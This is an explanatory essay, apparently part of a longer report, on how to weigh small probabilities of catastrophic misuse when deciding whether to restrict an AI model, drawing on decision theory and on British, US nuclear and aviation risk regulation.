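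**Very large losses.** "A $50 billion attack" is shorthand for a range of possible attacks. Suppose a successful major attack by criminals has a 90% chance of costing $10 billion, a 9% chance of costing $100 billion and a 1% chance of costing $1 trillion. The average is $28 billion, nearly three times the typical loss, and the least likely outcome contributes more than a third of it. If that outcome would cost $10 trillion instead, the average rises to $118 billion. The break-even probability for the original restriction is 4% using the typical loss, 1.4% using the first average and 0.34% using the second. It therefore depends mostly on the assumed cost of the worst outcome, which nobody has ever seen.

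Even the familiar losses are hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Indirect damage is a large part of the difficulty. Stewart and Mueller estimate that the attacks of September 11, 2001 caused losses of about $20 billion from deaths and about $30 billion from physical damage, but $50 billion to $150 billion from the effect on the US economy. Similarly, the money stolen from a bank in a large cyberattack could be a small part of the attack's total cost.

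Most customers would get their money back after a moderate attack. Walsh notes that in Australia a government scheme insures the first A$250,000 of a customer's deposits, and banks have to reimburse fraud when the customer is not at fault. This protects people who can't afford the loss, but it moves the cost to banks and taxpayers without reducing it. It also means that the person at risk, the person who pays and the company that decides whether to restrict the model are usually different. A developer that expected to bear only 1% of a $50 billion loss but the full $200 million cost of the restriction would calculate a break-even probability of 80% instead of 0.8%. This is a good reason not to leave the calculation to the developer alone.

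**Deaths.** Including deaths in a dollar total requires a price per life, which Stewart and Mueller set at $6.5 million. At that price, a bank attack that also led to 1,000 deaths, for instance because hospitals couldn't buy supplies, would cost an extra $6.5 billion, which barely changes the result. If a model helped someone start an epidemic that killed a million people, the harm would be $6.5 trillion. The same restriction would then break even at about 0.006%, or 1 in 16,000, so a probability that is tolerable for bank fraud can be far too high for biological weapons. These results depend on the price chosen. LaTourrette and Willis's estimate of expected terrorism losses rose from $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year when casualties were valued differently. Anyone who objects to trading lives against money can set a separate limit on deaths, as SB 53 does by counting harm to more than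 50 people as catastrophic whatever the financial damage.

A small risk adds up when it is taken repeatedly. If a company or an industry accepts an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each of 100 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%. To keep the total risk at 0.1%, it would have to limit the risk of each release to about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

This does not by itself make each restriction worthwhile. In the $50 billion case, restricting all 100 models would prevent about $2.5 billion of expected harm and cost $20 billion, eight times as much, which is the same ratio as for restricting one. Repetition matters more to someone who thinks society should not accept more than a certain total risk, or that a catastrophe would do damage no later benefits could make up for. Such a person should set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the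 releases. Philosophers disagree about whether expected harm is the right guide to rare disasters.

### What a short delay changes

A restriction can be temporary. Defenders had Mythos Preview for about nine weeks before Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a public model in the same class. A delay that short reduces C because the public loses nine weeks of benefits instead of a year's, or about $35 million at a rate of $200 million a year.

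The delay also makes a depend on what defenders fix before the release. If they fixed nothing in those nine weeks, attackers would mostly do the same damage nine weeks later, and a would be close to zero. If they use the time to fix flaws, the model is less dangerous when it comes out and stays that way, and a is roughly the share of the risk that those fixes remove.

If repairs remove 20% of the risk, the delay breaks even at an attack probability of 0.35% for a $50 billion attack, compared with 0.8% for the year-long restriction, and at less than 0.02% for a $1 trillion attack. At the staff's figure of 0.1%, repairs would have to remove about 70% of the risk to justify the delay for a $50 billion attack, but only 3.5% for a $1 trillion attack.

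The year-long restriction can be the better choice even though the delay has a lower break-even probability. With a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion attack, the delay prevents $200 million of expected harm at a cost of $35 million, a net gain of $165 million. The year-long restriction prevents $500 million at a cost of $200 million, a net gain of $300 million. The delay is worth considering at lower levels of risk, but once the risk is high enough, the longer restriction has the larger net gain.

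The break-even probability depends on how much defenders can repair in nine weeks, which is uncertain. By 22 May, six and a half weeks into Project Glasswing, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them (14%). If repairs removed 14% of the risk, the break-even probability for a $50 billion attack would be about 0.5%. But Anthropic projected that its model had found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity in the projects it scanned, and it had not yet reported most of them. Maintainers had patched 2% of that total, and if repairs removed only 2% of the risk, the break-even probability would be 3.5%.

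Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought it strange that so few flaws had been fixed and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details. Anthropic said that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, that some patches go unannounced, and that volunteers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The overload, at least, seems to have continued. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, although the company's dashboard showed 421. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, but the figures are Anthropic's own. Companies repairing their own products can move much faster. Mozilla, for example,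 found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

Repairing most of a system's flaws can leave most of the risk in place, because a thief needs only one way in. If a bank's software has 50 flaws, any of which would let a thief in, and he has an independent 10% chance of finding each, he is 99.5% likely to find at least one. Repairing 40 of them lowers his chance to 65%, so fixing 80% of the flaws removes only about a third of the risk. Defenders can do better by starting with the flaws that attackers are most likely to find and that expose the most money. Fixing a few of those could remove more risk than hundreds of minor patches.

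The same arithmetic can help a company decide when to end a delay. Each extra week costs about $3.8 million. If there is a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion attack, an extra week is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.4% of the original risk. A steady programme of repairs might achieve that every week for months. For a $50 billion attack, each week would have to remove nearly 8% of the original risk, and few defenders could keep that up for long. Once a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone, further delay prevents very little harm but still costs honest users the full $3.8 million a week.

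## Should very small probabilities be given full weight?

The expected harm of a risk is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm, so any probability, even 1 in a billion, matters if the harm is large enough. Someone who decides this way may end up withholding a useful model because of an event that almost certainly won't happen. Some philosophers accept that conclusion. Others would ignore probabilities below some cut-off, and some lawyers and economists would use a rule of precaution instead.

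### Parfit on small chances

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, lists ignoring small chances among the mistakes people make in moral arithmetic. His first example is voting in a US presidential election when the country had 200 million people. By one estimate, a voter in a large, closely contested state had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to the average American, the total benefit is $20 billion, and a 1 in 100 million chance of producing it is worth $200, so an altruist who can vote in an hour should probably do so.

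His other example is a nuclear engineer. Parfit allows that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not deserve any thought, but most people believe the engineer should take the same chance seriously when a million people could die. Engineers also run such risks repeatedly. If 100 reactors each have 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe, the engineers run that risk 100,000 times a day. The chance of a catastrophe within ten days is then about 63%.

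Parfit concludes that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it could affect a very large number of people or when people will take it a very large number of times, because the large number roughly cancels out the small one. He assumes that a very small chance still counts, and that a harm matters in proportion to how many people suffer it. Both exceptions apply to the imaginary bank model, since an attack could hurt millions of customers, and companies take the risk again each time they release a new model.

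Everyday behaviour gives his view some support. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* offers a different explanation. Riding a bike for 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, but people who wear helmets and seatbelts may be responding to a lifetime risk closer to 1 in 100, and could still think an isolated one-in-a-million risk deserves no attention. This is a fair reply about isolated risks, but it doesn't justify a company ignoring a small risk from one model when it will face the same decision with the next.

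### Fanaticism

Parfit's reasoning has no obvious stopping point, and *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) extends it to arbitrarily small probabilities. Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" to mean the view that, for any probability above zero and any certain gain, some finite prize is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain gain.

In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bednets, which is certain to save one person from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. A fanatic would fund it even if that chance were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's intuition is against this, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism means accepting something worse.

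One of Wilkinson's arguments moves in small steps from a certain gain to a tiny chance of a far larger one. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Accepting another equally slight drop in probability for a vastly larger number of lives also seems better. After enough steps, the probability is as small as you like, and if each option is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. An opponent can reply that at some point no increase in the number of lives makes up for the next drop in probability. Wilkinson admits that some people will see this as only a minor drawback.

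Another argument starts from the principle that multiplying all the outcomes by the same amount shouldn't change which option is better. If a 90% chance of saving two lives is better than saving one for certain, then a 90% chance of saving two million is better than saving one million for certain. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept a strange jump between two probabilities, which can be as close together as you like. No prize at the lower probability, however large, would be better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

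Wilkinson's last argument concerns events that nobody can now affect, such as how well people lived in the Bronze Age Indus Valley. Suppose someone cares about the total value of the world, past included, and thinks a certain long shot is no better than a safe option. With the right kind of uncertainty about the Indus Valley, the long shot has at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some, so this person ought to prefer it. But if archaeologists settled the facts, the person would go back to thinking it no better, whatever the facts turned out to be. He considers it irrational to hold a preference you know you would drop if you learned more.

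Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, doesn't find this argument persuasive, because the general principle behind it is also inconsistent with fanaticism. A restricted version of the principle still supports fanaticism, but the argument then depends on whether there is a good reason to accept the restriction.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case against giving very small probabilities full weight is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would keep such a promise at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, which is 2,000 times what is in the wallet. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

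The mugger now claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected net gain from accepting is 99 days. Pascal can't find a flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

Pascal handled the first offer well, since a promise usually becomes less believable as it becomes more generous. His error was arguably to give every promise the same probability, which let the mugger raise the prize without making it seem less likely. He might also have asked whether keeping his wallet had an equally remote chance of an equally large reward. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story, with a friend advising Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected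 value. These replies help, but they don't guarantee that the probability will fall as fast as the prize grows.

Each time a company's security staff lowered the probability of a disaster, someone who wanted the model withheld could imagine a larger disaster. A salesman could likewise respond to a lower probability of a cure by imagining that the model would cure more diseases.

### Probability cut-offs

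Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Wilkinson summarises Monton's main reason as "YOLO" ("you only live once"). Maximising expected value works well over many gambles because gains and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with odds of one in a quadrillion. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on decisions by countless people, so the averaging can work across all of them. This is more reassuring about small thefts than about a collapse of the banking system, which later gains might never make up for.

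The philosopher Nicholas Smith gives a different reason for ignoring very small probabilities. He argues that people have limited time and can't calculate with perfect precision, so any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error. If people may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, they should also be free to ignore outcomes whose probability is within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need its own margin of error, as would the next, until people could ignore everything. He adds that Smith seems to prefer a margin that varies with the decision, which is compatible with fanaticism.

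People who would ignore very small probabilities disagree about where to put the cut-off. In an essay of 1777, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, the French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. That is roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day, which such men don't worry about. His contemporary Condorcet arrived at about 1 in 145,000. An old actuarial treatise, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, mentions their disagreement and dismisses the question because the fraction is "arbitrary". According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's figure, and thinks that reasonable people can choose differently. All three cut-offs would exclude Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion but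 not the security staff's 1 in 1,000.

**Splitting a risk.** *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and, say, 1 million. Each result has a probability of about one in a million, so someone with Buffon's cut-off would ignore them all, even though the average prize is about $500,000 and you can't lose more than a dollar.

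A company could hide a risk in the same way. Suppose the bank model has a 0.1% chance of enabling a major attack during the year. If the company divides this evenly among 500 banks and 52 weeks, the chance of an attack on a particular bank in a particular week is about 1 in 26 million. Buffon's rule would let the company ignore every one of those risks, although together they add up to 1 in 1,000.

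*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a better version called tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes, except to break ties. Dividing an attack by bank and week then makes no difference, because the pieces are equally bad and so stay together in the ranking.

Even this version can change a decision when the chance of a successful major attack is 1 in 1,000. Suppose again that such an attack has a 90% chance of costing $10 billion, a 9% chance of costing $100 billion and a 1% chance of costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $28 million. The two larger outcomes have a combined probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, so ignoring the worst 1 in 10,000 of cases removes both and leaves $9 million. If the company could halve the risk by spending $10 million to limit the model's hacking abilities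 to vetted users, the restriction would prevent $14 million of expected harm with full weight, but only $4.5 million with the cut-off. It would therefore be worthwhile only with full weight.

**Taking a risk repeatedly.** If each of 100 releases carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, a company that applied Buffon's cut-off to each release would ignore a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. If it applied the cut-off to its whole release policy instead, it would have to decide whether the policy covers one year or twenty, and one company or the entire industry. It could usually get the answer it wanted by choosing the scope to suit. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that people who use cut-offs need a procedure for telling which small probabilities they may ignore, and that any such procedure either brings back fanaticism or leads to circular preferences.

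The basis for a small probability may matter more than its size. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. Parfit's engineer could base a failure rate of one in a million on tests of thousands of components, whereas Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion isn't based on anything. It seems reasonable to take the engineer's number at face value and to distrust Pascal's, even if Pascal's were larger.

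### Beckstead and Thomas's paradox

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of treating tiny probabilities has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

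There are three ways to respond. A "reckless" person makes all the trades. A "timid" person at some point refuses a trade that would make the prize enormously larger and the probability only slightly lower. Someone can approve of every trade and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first, but this means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

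Timidity has odd implications. Under a rule that ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 10,001 chance of a $1 trillion attack is preferable to a 1 in 9,999 chance of a $20,000 theft, because only the theft counts. Timid people must also let their choices depend on remote events they can't influence. If value has an upper limit, for instance, helping hundreds of millions of poor people could be almost worthless because life had gone very well in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about harms.

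Recklessness has its own problems. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of yielding 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of yielding 4, a 1/8 chance of yielding 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. A reckless person would therefore rather play again than keep any prize they could win. Under weak further assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. A society of such people might use nearly all its resources to search for an infinite benefit that it thought almost certainly didn't exist, even if it could have built a utopia instead.

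These problems arise in extreme cases. People can decide whether to insure a house without settling the paradox, and the same may be true of deciding whether to withhold a model.

### Precautionary principles

Governments and campaigners often appeal to a precautionary principle when risks are uncertain. In its weak form, the principle holds that a lack of proof is no excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN summit in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A company that followed this principle would add safeguards to the bank model before anyone had proved that criminals could use it to rob a bank.

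The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, so the company may not release the model until it has shown that the model is safe. OpenAI came close to this in August 2026, when it paused training because it could not rule out critical capabilities. According to Anthropic, the US officials who wanted safeguards that nobody could get around also came close.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak principle but argues that the strong one is paralysing, because every option carries risks, including restriction. Officials who withhold a new drug until somebody proves it safe protect patients from side effects, but people may die of the disease in the meantime. The strong principle similarly rules out both releasing the bank model, because criminals might use it, and withholding it, because a bank outside the vetted group might then miss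 the flaw that lets a thief in. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

Small chances of large benefits therefore have to count as well. Suppose public access has a 0.1% chance of enabling a $50 billion attack and a 0.05% chance of preventing an equally costly one by letting an engineer whom nobody had thought to vet find the flaw before attackers do. A restriction that halved the misuse risk would prevent $25 million of expected harm. If it also kept that engineer from using the model, it would add the same amount of expected harm, leaving no net gain even before counting the restriction's other costs.

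Sunstein does favour extra precaution against catastrophes. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argues that a disaster can do more damage than its direct losses suggest, that some of the damage may be irreversible, and that people tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced. It can therefore be sensible to spend more than the expected harm to prevent a catastrophe, much as homeowners pay more for insurance than their expected losses. If society counted every dollar of catastrophic loss as two, the break-even probability for the $200 million restriction and a $50 billion attack would fall from 0.8% to 0.4%. For the restriction to be justified at 0.1%, society would have to count each dollar as eight.

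### When maximin is defensible

Maximin, a more extreme form of precaution, means choosing the option with the best worst case, however unlikely that case is. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who followed this rule would turn down a far better job in another city if taking it required a flight, because the plane might crash.

Sunstein defends maximin only in narrow circumstances, similar to those the philosopher John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Decision-makers must have little basis for assigning probabilities, one option's worst case must be far worse than those of the others, and avoiding that outcome must not require giving up a great deal.

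Maximin doesn't suit the bank model well. The staff have at least a rough probability, and the restriction costs $200 million. The restriction also removes only half the risk, so the worst case is a successful attack with or without it, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. Maximin makes more sense for a short pause after a test reveals an unexpected ability, when the staff can't yet say how dangerous it is and a few days' delay does little harm.

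### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similarly cautious result without abandoning expected value. His "dismal theorem," from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), starts from the premise that people with little experience of a danger can't be confident that extreme outcomes are very improbable. If the damage from worse and worse outcomes grows at least as fast as their probability falls, the expected loss has no upper limit, and society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the danger.

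For example, suppose the bank model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a $10 billion attack, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion attack, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion attack, and so on. Each possibility adds $10 million to the expected harm, so if the series never ends, the total is infinite. If each tenfold increase in damage instead made an attack 100 times less likely, the total would be about $11 million. A few observed attacks probably wouldn't show which series was right, since almost all of the difference between the totals comes from attacks that have never happened.

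The economist William Nordhaus developed the main objection, which is that the theorem holds only if losses have no limit. Weitzman's model assumes that the loss in welfare becomes infinite as people's consumption approaches zero. This implies that people would give up nearly everything to avoid even the slightest chance of ruin, which they don't do. Weitzman acknowledged that capping losses makes the expected loss finite, but he pointed out that the answer may then depend heavily on where the cap is.

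The harm from a bank attack has a cap, because criminals can't destroy more than the economy contains. If the series stops at $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, it has five terms and the expected harm is $50 million. Raising the cap a thousandfold would add only $30 million. The company should therefore include extreme outcomes in its calculation, but they don't justify accepting unlimited losses to avoid an attack.

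### The bank case at three probabilities

The table applies these views to a $50 billion attack and a year-long restriction that costs $200 million and removes half the risk.

| View | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | Restrict (prevents $250 million of expected harm) | Release (would prevent $25 million) | Release (would prevent $25) |
| Buffon's cut-off | Restrict | Release | Release (ignores the risk) |
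| Monton's cut-off | Restrict | Release | Release |
| Strong precaution | Restrict until somebody proves the model safe | The same | The same |
| Maximin | No preference | No preference | No preference |

A cut-off that excused the company from acting on a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe would be hard to defend. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and he takes this as evidence that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable.

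At 1 in 1,000, full weight and both cut-offs lead to the same decision, which is to restrict the model if the attack would cost $1 trillion. Whether to restrict it depends on how large the attack would be and what the restriction costs, as similar decisions do for a fire insurer or an engineer. A cut-off as high as Buffon's can still matter when much of the expected harm comes from the least likely outcomes, but anyone worried about catastrophes has good reason to choose a lower one.

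At a probability of 1 in a billion, Buffon would ignore the risk, while a supporter of full weight would calculate that the restriction prevents $25 of expected harm. They would disagree about what to do only if the attack could cost more than $400 quadrillion, which is thousands of times the world's annual output. Even human extinction would fall short of that amount if only people alive today counted. At $6.5 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people come to $52 quadrillion, and the restriction would prevent $26 million of expected harm.

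The result changes if future generations count. Suppose extinction would prevent the lives of a thousand times as many people as are alive now. The restriction would then prevent about $26 billion of expected harm and seem well worth its cost. But the decision would depend almost entirely on a guess about the number of future people, and Pascal's mugging becomes a real worry.

The same guess would also multiply the benefits of releasing the model. If public access had a 1 in a billion chance of causing extinction but a 2 in a billion chance of preventing it, perhaps by helping somebody develop a vaccine in time, withholding the model would be more dangerous. Security staff can gather evidence about whether a model is more likely to help bank robbers or the engineers trying to stop them, but they have no way to tell which of two chances this small is larger.

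## How do nuclear power, aviation and other fields fix acceptable risk?

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to set limits on risk even though philosophers disagree about small probabilities. British officials mostly left these limits to experts until 1986. That year Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which became a model for regulating other British industries.

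### Britain's three bands

HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who accept a risk are content to leave it more or less as it is. People who tolerate one put up with it for the sake of some benefit, and expect somebody to keep checking it and to reduce it where possible. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* turns this distinction into three bands, with these figures for members of the public:

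| Band | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops unless the operator reduces the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE usually asks for nothing more |

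For workers the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. The public gets ten times more protection because other people impose the risk on them.

HSE justified these figures partly by comparing them with everyday risks. In Britain around 1990, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 10,000 from traffic, 1 in a million from gas explosions and fires at home, and 1 in 10 million from lightning. But people who put up with a risk in daily life do not necessarily accept a similar risk that someone else imposes on them. Someone who goes rock climbing alone every weekend, at a yearly risk of about 1 in 100, may still object to a far smaller risk from a factory next door.

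The upper limits seldom determine whether regulators act. Construction workers had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000, well inside the limit of 1 in 1,000. Gas killed only about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because they could have cheaply prevented the risk to their tenants. HSE calls its figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, but companies often treat them as targets. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises this practice.

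HSE advises against most significant new housing developments near chemical plants where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit. It is stricter about new housing because refusing permission costs much less than making an existing neighbourhood safer. The same reasoning favours a stricter limit before an AI model is launched than afterwards. Hundreds of millions of people already had access to Fable 5 when the US government forced its withdrawal.

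### As low as reasonably practicable

In the middle band, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions are not reasonably practicable. The main legal precedent is Edwards v. National Coal Board, a 1949 case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to HSE, the Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to remove it. British regulators deliberately favour safety in this comparison, so an operator can refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

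To compare costs with deaths, HSE valued each death prevented at about £1 million in 2001 prices, a figure from the appraisal of road schemes. This is a value for small reductions in risk, not a price for a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.005 a year. If preventing one death is valued at £1 million, a device that halves the risk is worth £2,500 a year. Even if the operator had to spend ten times that, £25,000 a year would not pay for one safety engineer.

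The tilt towards safety could reverse the result for the imaginary bank model. If a $50 billion attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance, restricting access to that model costs eight times the expected harm it prevents. A regulator would require the restriction if "grossly disproportionate" meant more than ten times the expected harm, but not if it meant more than three times. A heavy tilt is harder to justify for AI models than for mines, though, because a mine owner profits from the coal and pays for the roof supports, whereas much of the cost of restricting a model falls on honest users.

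### Accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk can miss a catastrophe. If a pandemic that killed 8 million people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the average person in the world would have a yearly risk of dying in it of only 1 in a million. That is on the edge of HSE's lowest band, even though the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

HSE therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The imaginary pandemic would exceed that limit by a factor of five.

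This criterion came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed studies of the danger, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE later used that risk as a benchmark for other sites. It warns that the criterion may not be valid for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, and a cyberattack is much less like a chemical accident than either of those.

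Regulators plot risks of this kind on a frequency-severity curve, or "FN-curve". The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. If a plant's curve passes through 50 deaths at 1 in 10,000 and 500 deaths at 1 in 100,000, the plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills at least 50 people, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills at least 500. The chance of an accident that kills between 50 and 499 people is the difference, 9 in 100,000.

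At 50 deaths, the plant's accident frequency is half of what HSE's criterion allows. Whether the plant passes at 500 deaths depends on how steeply the limit falls as deaths rise. The table extends HSE's limit to higher death tolls in two ways.

| Deaths, at least | Limit falls in proportion to deaths | Limit falls with the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
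| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

The plant meets the proportional rule, but its accident frequency is five times what the steeper rule permits. Dutch planners long used a guideline of the steeper kind, which limited accidents killing ten or more people to 1 in 100,000 a year and those killing 100 or more to 1 in 10 million a year.

One reason for a steep limit is that, besides killing people, a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a community. Another is that estimates for the rarest accidents are usually the least reliable, so a stricter limit leaves room for error. The objection is that a steep limit gives a death in a large accident more weight than a death in a small one. The Dutch guideline in effect treated one accident that killed 100 people as equivalent to 100 accidents that killed ten each, which would kill 1,000 people in all. A regulator who follows such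 a rule may save fewer lives with the same money.

The choice of rule changes the tolerable risk for the bank model by a factor of 50. If society tolerated a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $1 billion attack, the proportional rule would allow a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $50 billion attack, and the steeper rule only 1 in 250,000. The security staff's figure of 1 in 1,000 exceeds both limits. But the starting figure of 1 in 100 is invented, and no parliament has made a decision about AI misuse like the one about Canvey Island.

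### Nuclear safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, based its 1986 safety goals on comparisons with other causes of death. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of death from cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. If ordinary accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, roughly the US rate at the time, the first goal comes to 1 in 2 million a year.

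Estimating deaths near a plant requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and medicine, so engineers usually use simpler measures. According to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, the regulator adopted subsidiary goals of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large, early release of radioactive material. Like capability thresholds for AI models, these goals stand in for a harm that is harder to estimate. They work fairly well because engineers understand how core damage leads to a release, whereas nobody understands as well how a model's skill at finding software flaws leads to stolen money.

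A country with 100 reactors, each exactly at the US core-damage goal of 1 in 10,000 per year, would have about a 1% chance of core damage each year and a 26% chance over 30 years. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the US goal, though it combines reactors with very different designs and regulators.

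The NRC insists that safety goals are "goals" and not limits, a point its staff had to write into the policy.

Under its guidance on changes to existing plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will normally consider a change that adds less than 1 in a million to the yearly frequency of core damage. It considers an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 only if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000, and it normally rejects larger increases. It describes these boundaries as "intentionally blurry" because the risk estimates rest on assumptions and can leave out dangers. For example, analysts can't yet calculate how much a badly run organisation adds to a plant's risk.

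In March 2026 the commission approved an optional licensing route for new reactors that makes risk estimates more important but the limits less uniform. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). This suits unfamiliar designs, but it also gives applicants more chance to choose a measure that makes their design look safer.

### One in a billion per flight hour

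Koessler and colleagues report that, under US aviation guidance from 1988, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators call such a failure "extremely improbable".

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains where the one-in-a-billion figure came from. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours, and engineers attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours. They set a target of one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the target equally among them, which gave a limit of one per billion flight hours for each failure.

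Engineers calculate the probability of failure from component failure rates and the use of backups, because testing a part for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure seems.

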